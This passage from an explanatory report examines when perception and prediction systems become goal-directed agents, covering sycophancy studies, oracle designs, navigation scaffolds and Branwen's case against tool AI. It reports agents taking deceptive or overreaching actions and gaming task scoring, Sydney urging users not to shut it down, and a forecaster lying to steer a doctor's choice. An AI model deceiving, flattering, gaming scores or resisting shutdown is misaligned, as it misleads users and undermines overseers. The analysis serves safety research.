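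OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but its account doesn't isolate the cause. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. A clean test would train two copies of the model that differed only in whether training used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company did not describe one.

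In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common AI flattery is and how it affects people. They gave more than 11,000 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a signature.

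The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person did not significantly reduce its influence.

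People also rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source. An answer that tells someone they were right can therefore make them surer of it and then get a higher rating from them. If developers train on such ratings, the answer influences its own score, much as the forecast of a bank run does.

All the study's participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people more self-critical. The researchers also didn't train a model on the participants' ratings. The experiments show that such training would reward flattery, but not that it is why the 11 models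 flatter.

### A goal or a selected tendency

Training can select these models for winning approval without the models pursuing it. By the working definition used here, a model has approval as a goal only if it would change its answers on learning that different answers now won approval.

Neither OpenAI's account nor the work of Cheng and colleagues includes that test. A tester could describe the same quarrel to a model several times, adding in one version that the user gives high ratings only to frank criticism, and in another that nobody will rate the answer. If the model kept agreeing with the user, it would have a habit of agreeing. If it switched to criticism in the first version, it might be seeking approval or only following what sounds like a request for criticism. To find out which, the tester could hide the same information in a document the model wasn't told to use, and see whether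 its answers still followed the ratings.

The models trained by Williams and Carroll come closer to having a goal, because they treated vulnerable users differently from others. But training had rewarded manipulation with vulnerable users and ordinary behaviour with the rest, so a model could learn a separate response for each group without predicting what either would do next. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if the models produced new tactics for a kind of user that was not in their training.

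When a company trains models on user ratings, the training process adapts its outputs to their effects. If users began to reward bluntness, the process would produce blunter models. Kenton and colleagues would therefore count the process as an agent, even if no single model it produced was one. On the present evidence, that seems the best description of sycophancy. It also means that a company can get steering behaviour from a model with no goals by continuing to train on the reactions the model causes.

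### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a system only for answers that nobody sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this design for a question-answering system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and call it a "counterfactual Oracle". Occasionally, at random, a program hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. It can't gain anything by influencing readers, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

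One experiment used a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network published 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only published prediction that would have come true for this company was 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that were kept hidden.

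Users therefore get a correct answer about what would happen without the forecast. That is useful if this is what they want to know, or if publication matters little. It is much less useful for a bank run, where readers want to know what will happen now that everyone has seen the number. The method also works only for questions whose answers a program can eventually check. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second system the same question, the first system may predict the effects of the second one's answer, which defeats the purpose of hiding the first.

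A street app that learned from use in this way would have to stay silent at random moments. If it produced 12 sentences a minute and hid one in 1,000, it would go silent unexpectedly about every 83 minutes of walking, perhaps just as a car approached. The company could instead run a silent copy alongside the speaking one, but this would have the problem of the second system, because the walker would still react to the speaking copy and the silent copy would learn from the result.

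### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen after each possible action and then choose an action. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. But it gives the forecaster a reason to influence the choice.

Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%. If a forecaster reports this honestly, the doctor will choose the first treatment, and the forecaster's expected log score will be −0.69. If the forecaster falsely reports that the first works for only 20%, the doctor will choose the second, whose results are more predictable, and the expected score will rise to −0.56. Nobody will discover the lie, because the doctor never tries the first treatment.

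Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the others' average. A more predictable treatment would raise everyone's score equally, so nobody gains from promoting it. The doctor believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster lies about the first treatment and the other honestly reports 50%, the doctor still chooses the first, and the liar scores −0.92 while the honest forecaster scores −0.69. After subtraction, the liar's score is −0.22 and the honest forecaster's is +0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this competition, the doctor chooses the treatment they would most prefer if they knew the truth.

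In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the choice. The competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did. However, the main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two language models trained on similar data may make the same errors, and their scores would then cancel.

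A walker could use such a system to compare crossing now with waiting. This would remove the forecasts' influence on what they predict only if the forecasts affected the walker's safety solely through that choice. A forecast that also made the walker hurry or listen less carefully would still influence the outcome it predicted.

### Treating the answer as an intervention

In LawZero's design, the predictor still models its own influence, but ordinary program code chooses the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the predictor, for many values of q, "if you were to output q, how probable would the event be?" In the bank example, the predictor would return f(q) for each q, and the code would find that the forecasts that come true are 10%, 60% and 90%. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers, so it has no incentive to favor one of these forecasts.

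Somebody still has to choose among the three. Bengio and colleagues would have the code choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If no forecast comes true exactly, the code can publish the one with the smallest error. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the answer that commits least about the future, a rule that ignores consequences. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the newspaper would publish 60%, and six banks in ten would suffer a run. Under a rule that favoured the bank's survival, it would publish 10%. An honest forecaster could publish either, so whoever writes the rule partly decides what happens to the bank.

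The predictor also has to answer these hypothetical questions correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this remains an open problem. Records show only what happened after published forecasts. A newspaper that has never forecast more than a 15% chance of a bank run has no direct evidence of how its readers would react to a forecast of 90%, and publishing one to find out could cause the run.

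## What has to be added to a perception system to make it an agent

In LawZero's design, ordinary program code chooses which forecast to publish, so the whole system can have a preference that its predictor lacks. A programmer can give a captioning model a goal in much the same way, with a few lines of code.

### Three components of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others and acting accordingly) and intelligence (learning, memory and reasoning). A scale's only affordance is displaying weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Each component is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

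One argument is that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances greatly reduces the risk. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, or ways to act. A system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Such a system could still cause harm by accident.

A captioning model built on a large language model already has much of the intelligence an agent needs. The other two components, affordances and goals, are easy to add. A motor controller or a network connection provides affordances, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that developers can easily give a language model goals through a scaffold (program code around the model), instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Leaving out a component therefore protects people only until someone adds it.

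### Other scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that people have to carry out what the system proposes. A system with a small range of actions scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one. By that rule, a street app that speaks to a walker scores 2, and the same model connected to a wheelchair's brakes scores 3.

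Their scores for ChatGPT-3.5 are 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for each of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one point higher on everything except generality. AlphaGo scores 2 for goal complexity, lower than ChatGPT-3.5, although AlphaGo chooses moves to win and ChatGPT-3.5 mostly answers requests. The scale seems to measure how complicated a goal a system can handle once somebody supplies one, not whether the system has a goal of its own.

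In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concentrates on a more dangerous kind of system, one that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would allow it to do. He calls this understanding strategic awareness. He adds that such a system can consist of many smaller interacting systems, so a safety check that examines each part separately could miss it.

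### A camera, three readings and a rule

Suppose an engineer mounts a camera on a wheeled robot and connects the camera to a captioning model with frozen weights. The model gives any caption a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If "door" has a probability of 0.60 as the first word and "ahead" has 0.92 as the next, then "door ahead" has a probability of about 0.55. A program can read this number without having the model generate a caption.

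The engineer's program has four steps:

1. Take a picture to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right.
2. For each picture, read the probability of the caption "door ahead".
3. Stop if the highest reading is above 0.9.
4. Otherwise, move half a metre in the direction with the highest reading and return to step 1.

In the first round, the readings are 0.12, 0.55 and 0.31, so the robot moves straight ahead. The readings come from separate pictures and need not add up to 1. Then somebody pushes a trolley into the robot's path. The next readings are 0.34, 0.08 and 0.22, so the robot goes left. If the model recognises doors well, the robot will reach one from many starting points.

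The goal lies in the program's rule for choosing a direction. If the engineer changes "door" to "stairs", the robot looks for stairs. If the engineer changes "highest" to "lowest" in step 4, the robot moves away from doors, even though the model returns the same numbers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that having a goal requires a choice between that goal and plausible alternatives, such as its opposite. Here the engineer makes that choice with a single word in the program. Specifying a target word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, whereas learning to recognise the target took a whole training run.

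This robot is only a weak agent. If someone swaps the wires to its wheels, it turns right whenever the door is on the left and never corrects itself, much like a thermostat connected to an air conditioner. The engineer can fix this with a few more lines of code that record how the reading changes after each command. Suppose turning towards the best view used to raise the "door ahead" reading by an average of 0.10 and now lowers it by 0.10. After a few bad turns, the program would switch to the opposite command. The whole system would then adapt when the effects of its outputs change, as the working definition of a goal requires, even though the captioning model is still the same.

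### Robots that already work this way

Robotics researchers have been building more elaborate versions of this loop for several years. In *VLFM* (2023), a vision-language model small enough for a consumer laptop scores camera views against a text prompt without generating text. The robot uses the scores to choose which unexplored area to visit next. *SemNav* (2025) instead asks GPT-4o for a single number, the likelihood of finding a named object "if I move in this direction." In one example, an older captioning model gave a low score to the hallway that led to a couch, so the robot searched another room first. When GPT-4o scored the hallway higher, the robot went straight through it.

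The question in SemNav is already about the result of an action, so answering it is closer to grading a chess move than to describing a picture.

*Structure over Reasoning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model needs to do little of the navigation itself. At each step, the program asks a small vision-language model which direction looks like the goal and whether the view justifies stopping. Sometimes it also asks which unexplored area fits the route instructions. Ordinary code records the answers on a map, measures distances and chooses where to go. The system had a higher average success rate than four others that needed no task-specific training, including leading designs in which the model chooses every move. Its lead over the strongest of the four was uncertain on one of the two types of instruction. The researchers tried thirteen ways of giving the model more of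 the navigation, and none reliably improved the results. The system also runs on a four-legged robot.

Good navigation takes more than a good perception model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a weather emulator or a video generator can predict how a scene will change without containing a planner, and that acting well also requires exploration, a specified reward and search. In these robots, people wrote most of those additional parts as ordinary code.

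### Errors and responsibility

As with the chess classifier and its loop, the best candidate for an agent is the model and the program together. This matters for safety because we may learn little about how the combination will behave by testing the model alone.

Suppose the model gives a false reading above 0.9 for 1% of pictures without a door. If it only wrote captions, one caption in 100 would be wrong for such pictures. But the robot takes three pictures per step, so it takes 150 over 50 steps in a building with no door in sight. A single false reading makes it stop in the wrong place, and if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Errors in neighbouring pictures are not independent, which changes the figure, but a robot that keeps looking until it gets a high reading will tend to find the model's mistakes.

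Stopping is a weak point of such systems. *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2025) uses a version of the task in which a robot has up to 500 steps and succeeds only if it stops within a metre of the right kind of object. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, they found that the rules for stopping mattered most.

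Responsibility is also harder to assign when several people build an agent. In September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents after some of OpenAI's agents had entered another company's computers without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked why the law should not simply make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. That rule is easiest to apply when one company trains the model, writes the scaffold and runs the agent.

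The door-seeking robot could involve a company that trains and releases the captioning model, an engineer who writes the loop and a customer who types the target word. If the customer types "person" and the robot follows someone home, the company had little control over that. If the robot drives into a glass door because the model captioned it as an open doorway, the company may bear more of the blame, though the engineer chose to rely on a single reading. Responsibility should probably depend on who chose the goal, who connected the motors and who vouched for the model's accuracy.

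Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with the environment and tools that developers give it, and they ask when a modified agent becomes a different agent. Their scales would not answer that question for the robot. Changing "door" to "person" leaves its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality unchanged, but most people would want to know about the change. A regulator would need a record of the goal as well as the four scores.

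### Memory, tools and a standing instruction

Developers can extend a street app in the same way if it runs on a language model. The simplest addition is memory. A program saves notes about what happened and includes them in the next prompt. A frozen model's sentence would otherwise depend only on the current picture and prompt, but with notes it may also depend on how this walker responded to earlier warnings, such as ignoring "car approaching" twice and stopping at "danger". The model could use this information to choose words for their effect, although the information doesn't give it a reason to do so.

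Tools are programs that treat some of the model's outputs as commands, for example to phone a taxi or request a green light at a crossing. A standing instruction is a line of text that the program adds to every prompt, such as "Get the user to the pharmacy by five o'clock." According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, memory lets a system carry out sequences of actions that persist over time, and better reasoning lets it get around obstacles without human guidance.

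These additions have more effect together than separately, because notes alone only record the journey, and a model with only an instruction has little idea of how the journey is going. Suppose the app has both, the time is 4:50 and the pharmacy is nine minutes away. The walker is waiting at a red light on a quiet road. "Wait" is the accurate advice, but "road clear" would be more likely to get the walker there on time. Whether the deadline would lead a model to say "road clear" depends on its training and the rest of the prompt. A tester could find out by giving it the same pictures with and without the deadline.

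The goal in this example is a line of text that anyone with access to the prompt can read or delete. That makes it easier to control than a goal in the weights, at least if the model doesn't already have a similar tendency.

### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning can put such a tendency into the weights. Suppose the company gives the app a reward of 1 whenever the walker reaches the pharmacy on time. At 12 sentences a minute, the app produces 240 sentences in a 20-minute walk. If the walk succeeds, training makes all of them more probable, including any false "road clear" that saved a minute and happened to do no harm.

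If that kind of sentence raises the proportion of punctual arrivals from 60% to 70% and causes an accident on one walk in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training walks will include no accident. Training would nearly always reinforce such sentences for improving punctuality without penalizing them for accidents. The system could also keep producing them after the standing instruction is removed, because the habit no longer depends on the prompt.

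Even with a correct reward, training can still produce the wrong goal, as with the maze planner that looked for red things instead of doors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

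Training a model to act may also make it a worse predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared base language models, trained only to predict text, with assistants made by training those models further on human preferences. It measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The assistants had higher perplexity than their base models on ordinary web text and even on records of conversations with assistants. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text in question.

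The assistants were much better than base models at predicting their own output. On its own text, an assistant gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to the same prompt, as though the answers shared an outline.

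The paper argues that this trade-off may be fundamental. To carry out a long task, an agent has to rely on its own later actions, so it benefits from making its future predictable. A predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty in what it predicts. This argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from two families of models that are now old. They were further trained for conversation, which is a mild form of acting compared with running software for days. The paper also covers only one training run of each model.

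If the same thing happened to a street app, training it to get walkers to the pharmacy could make its estimates of whether a car is coming less reliable. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest combining a model that predicts with a second model that acts and can consult the first. This would keep the estimates separate from the pressure to arrive on time, which LawZero also wants, but the combination would still be an agent.

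### Christiano's list

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described five ways a system that only predicts text could come to pursue goals, in reply to the forum question *how would a language model become goal directed*. They differ mainly in where the goal comes from.

At the time, the most common way to turn a text model into an agent was imitation, in which the model continues a text by someone who has a goal. Christiano saw little danger in this if the person being imitated means well. A user can also state an outcome and have the model fill in the action that led to it. For a street app, the model might be asked to complete the sentence "The walker reached the pharmacy at 4:55 because at 4:50 the app told her to". Or a program can use the model to predict the consequences of many actions, and then the program chooses the action with the best consequences.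 The door-seeking robot does a crude version of this, since it compares present views instead of predicted results. Developers can also fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning.

In Christiano's remaining route, training produces a planner whose planning generalises in unexpected ways. He considered this more speculative than the routes that use prompts, loops or rewards, and knew of no worrying examples. But he thought it would be the most worrying route if it happened, because a model that predicted well only to serve some other goal might also pass safety tests only to serve that goal.

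One commenter thought that training a model to fill in the actions for a stated outcome might be safer than reinforcement learning. Such a model learns which actions go with good and bad results, and it produces effective actions only when the user asks for a good result. Another commenter replied that a simulated agent could cause almost the same trouble as a real one. Both have a point, because a goal in the prompt disappears when the user changes the prompt, but until then the actions can be just as harmful.

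Not every route is equally open to every perception system. A captioning model trained from scratch on photographs cannot complete the sentence about the pharmacy, but a programmer can put a loop around it or train it on rewards, as with any other model. The person who asked the question returned in 2026 and said the answer now seemed "blindingly obvious".

### A predictor that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong essay, describes a hypothetical, very capable language model with no wants, no memory between queries and no conception of itself as a particular machine. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea,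 and runs all of that code.

The program is a simple agent, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. To write it, the model only had to predict what a helpful, knowledgeable assistant would say, and such an assistant would know that programs can call language models. No hidden motive was needed. The essay concludes that people worry too much about whether a model is secretly an agent. It attributes the danger to strong optimisation, because a system that is good at finding effective answers will find that agents are effective.

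The owner in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. If the owner had run it, the essay says, it might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, copies of it would have improved one another until they formed a powerful system that nobody designed. That outcome takes many steps, and the essay makes each one plausible without showing that it is likely. The essay also grants that a model without goals seems safer in one respect, since an agent might have tried to persuade the owner to run the code.

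The early part of the story requires much less. A model is intelligent enough to write a program that contains a goal, and a person supplies the affordances by running it. If a scaffold runs whatever code the model writes, the owner has no chance to refuse. A label classifier can't write such a program because none of its labels is a program. A captioning app built on a language model might, if it accepted open-ended questions and a person or scaffold ran the code in its answers.

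### Five systems compared

The entries in the table are judgements about typical systems. A robot policy, such as VLA-0, is a model that turns camera images into movements.

| System | What it can do | Where a goal could come from | What it keeps between steps | Range of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label classifier | Return labels from a fixed list | A program that acts on the labels | Nothing | Its labels |
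| Captioning app | Speak to a walker | The prompt, the program around it or training on users' reactions | Usually nothing | Narrow if trained from scratch, broad if built on a language model |
| Robot policy | Move an arm | The instruction and the demonstrations it copies | Usually little | Physical tasks, plus whatever its language model knew |
| Chat assistant | Write to a person | The user's request and training on people's ratings | The conversation | Broad |
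| Long-running software agent | Run code, use websites and send messages | The instruction, the scaffold and reinforcement learning on tasks | Files and notes | Broad |

Affordances, memory and training on tasks all increase between the last two rows, while knowledge increases little. The best evidence of systems exceeding their instructions also comes from the last row. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that had gone far beyond their assigned tasks seemed motivated mainly by learning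 how those tasks were scored. Such motives fit the view that the agents' goals came from their tasks and training, though neither report isolates the cause.

No comparable case seems to be known for a frozen perception system. Misclassification alone can explain the harm such systems have caused, as when the gun detector flagged a packet of crisps. This is only moderate evidence that they lack goals. A model that receives one picture at a time, with no memory or tools, has almost no opportunity to exceed its task, and few people have looked for signs that it would.

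If the door-seeking robot passes a life-sized poster of a door, the reading may rise above 0.9 and the robot will stop. This resembles cheating, since the robot has satisfied its rule without reaching a door, but it happens only because the model misclassifies the poster. If an engineer trained the robot to obtain high readings, it might learn to look for posters.

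## Whether capable tools are likely to stay tools

Engineers choose whether to give a perception system motors, memory or a reward for results, so whether tools stay tools depends partly on what developers and their customers gain from these additions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person, and that acting also makes a system better at perceiving and predicting.

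### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If people take a share h of the time and the software's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s gets, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/h. If people take half the time, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed, and if they take a tenth, the limit is tenfold. Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision.

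Better software also increases the gain from removing the person who approves its decisions. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person. Removing the person would double the speed. If engineers first make the program ten times as fast, a decision takes 5.5 seconds, and removing the person then makes the process 11 times as fast.

People may also come to add more mistakes than they catch. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders, but later players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. According to Branwen, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

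Customers usually want a result more than a prediction. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for where its recommendations led. Its lead researcher said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years, and added, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." Branwen doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example, is a tool. Google presumably tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase use and advertising revenue. By this report's working definition, that would make the selection process goal-directed, though not necessarily the route planner.

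The pressure is weaker when approval takes little of the total time. If a blind pedestrian spends one minute of a 20-minute walk deciding when to cross, an app that made every decision instantly would shorten the walk by only 5%. The pressure is much stronger when a program writes code in ten minutes and then waits three hours for approval.

A reviewer may also be worth the delay. If review costs £1 per decision and catches one mistake per 1,000 decisions, a company saves money by keeping the reviewer as long as the average mistake would cost it more than £1,000. But if most of the harm falls on a pedestrian rather than the company, the company may remove the reviewer too early. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. AISafety.info, an introductory website, adds that some people will build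 agents without a commercial reason.

### How acting can improve perception

Branwen considers the second argument more important. A system can learn and infer more efficiently if it chooses which parts of its input to process, how long to compute, which examples to study and which experiments to run.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a van is hiding an approaching car from a camera. The best a fixed camera can do is report 0.30, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If the camera can move a metre to the left, where its view gives the right answer 95% of the time, the average loss falls to about 0.18. More training on the original view could not achieve this, because the picture doesn't show whether a car is there.

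Choosing examples can speed up learning in the same way. Suppose a model has to learn the lowest light level at which its camera can detect a kerb, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With randomly chosen photographs, it would need about 1,000 labels. If it could choose each photograph from the middle of the remaining range, ten would be enough, because each label halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real problems are rarely this tidy, and Branwen says the theoretical result behind such speedups comes from a toy problem.

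Systems that learn only from recorded human behaviour can also fail in situations the recordings don't cover. For example, Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data tried them. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

These examples use the word "action" very broadly. A network that gives more weight to one corner of a picture changes nothing outside the computer, and one that chooses which stored photographs to study changes only itself. A developer can allow both, and even let the camera turn, without giving the system control of the traffic lights. Branwen replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that a system can do more as it controls more of the layers in between.

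That may be true of performance, but the extra gains can be small. In one of Branwen's own examples, letting each customer choose the shorter of two queues, instead of joining one at random, greatly reduces the longest delays, but a choice of three or more adds little. Similarly, the robots that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested did not reliably navigate better when the model did more of the work.

The reward also affects where the moving camera learns to point. If engineers reward it for accurate captions of whatever it looks at, it may learn to face a blank wall, which is easy to caption. It would have to look left if they rewarded it for correctly answering "Is anything coming from the left?"

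### The proof that agents include tools

Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, so some agent can do whatever a given tool does. If T is the set of possible tools, A the set of possible agents and V(x) the performance of system x, then A contains T, and therefore

max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

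The inequality holds, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not produce either. Branwen states that he is assuming the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and operates long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring.

This can take a lot of data. Suppose a street app can use speech alone or add a vibrating belt that steers the walker. Crossings go smoothly 90% of the time with speech alone and 88% of the time with the belt. The company would need about 3,800 crossings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a standard statistical test. The belt would spoil about 76 crossings during the trial. A company that never added the belt would avoid spoiling those crossings, but would also miss any benefit if the belt turned out to help.

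The proof is also about performance, not safety. Because A contains T, the worst possible agent is at least as harmful as the worst possible tool. V is only what the developers measure, which may be a poor guide to safety, as with the app rewarded for punctual arrivals.

### Agents as one product among many

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI need not be a general agent. It models AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can be as general as any single agent. In this model, developers can supply agents as one class of product, but progress does not depend on them.

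Drexler answers the argument about speed by distinguishing people who take part in every step from people who guide and monitor. In AI research, he argues, people can guide and monitor from outside the main loop, so oversight doesn't have to slow it down. This works best where mistakes are reversible, as when a supervisor can discard a bad experiment the next morning. It works less well where they aren't, as when a pedestrian steps into traffic.

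Drexler also argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. A translation system may translate better if it knows a lot about the world, but it still only translates. The same could hold for a street app built on a large language model, as long as its training and prompts keep it to describing streets. He also warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

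LawZero's Scientist AI, a more specific alternative, keeps goals out of the predictor and puts any choice of action in ordinary code that people can audit. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* similarly proposes combining AI models with traditional software so that only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable. People can learn what such a system is for by auditing the code, but not how it will behave. For example, anyone could read the four steps of the door-seeking robot's program, but its worst mistakes would come from the model's false readings.

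Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties could still be powerful tools. On this view, AlphaGo is an acceptable tool even though it plays to win, because it is narrow and people can easily control it.

Keep The Future Human proposes that governments track and cap the computation used to train and run AI. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. For systems with some autonomy, it asks for guarantees that give a probability of failure and a justification for that number, as in other safety-critical industries.

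Rules of this kind address Branwen's economic argument better than voluntary restraint does. A company that keeps its people involved in decisions loses business to one that doesn't, but a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Caps on computation are less useful against small additions to an existing model, because a programmer may turn the model into an agent by putting a loop around it while staying under the cap. Liability would have to cover that case.

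### Why agents need world models

Branwen observes that an agent benefits from being good at prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger claim for agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as an approximation of P, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. Their agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query such an agent can then work out P with an error of at most

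√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its first action reveals which one it considers more achievable. Suppose pressing the button at a crossing produces a green light within a minute 90% of the time. A tester could let a robot aim for either more than k green lights in 100 presses, or k or fewer. A competent robot would choose the first goal for every k up to 89 and the second from 90 upwards. The switching point shows that its behaviour depends on a probability of about 0.9, even if nobody can find that number in its weights.

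With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error for this button to about 0.045. Longer goals require a more accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If pressing the button causes an accident once in 10,000 times, the formula allows an error of about 0.0015, which is 15 times the true probability. An agent could therefore be generally competent and still badly misjudge a rare danger.

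The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe its complete state. These assumptions do not hold for a street. Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem does not extend to agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent's choices reveal nothing useful about P, even if they are the best possible.

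A system with a world model is not necessarily an agent. The proof derives a model from a competent agent and does not show the converse. A table of probabilities gives the likely result of each action without ranking the results. One robot could use the table to get green lights and another to keep the lights red. Richens and colleagues describe planning as combining a world model with a goal to produce a policy, so the model alone does not determine the policy.

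A better world model makes adding a goal more worthwhile, because the same few lines of code will produce a more capable agent.

### The forecast of 2012

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben_West (2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum how the prediction had turned out.

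JP Addison answered that "both were fairly wrong". He said single systems had become useful for many more things than supporters of tool AI would have expected, yet were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency. Habryka objected that the models were predicting humans, who are quite agentic, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. RobertM thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety, because any system that produces effective plans is steering towards some outcome.

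In April 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo said he would count himself as very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn during use. He made an exception for the case where people had coordinated to slow progress towards agents. The systems of late 2026 already don't fit that description, because they carry out long series of actions with nobody approving each one. It is less clear whether they learn during use, since an agent can store notes without changing its weights.

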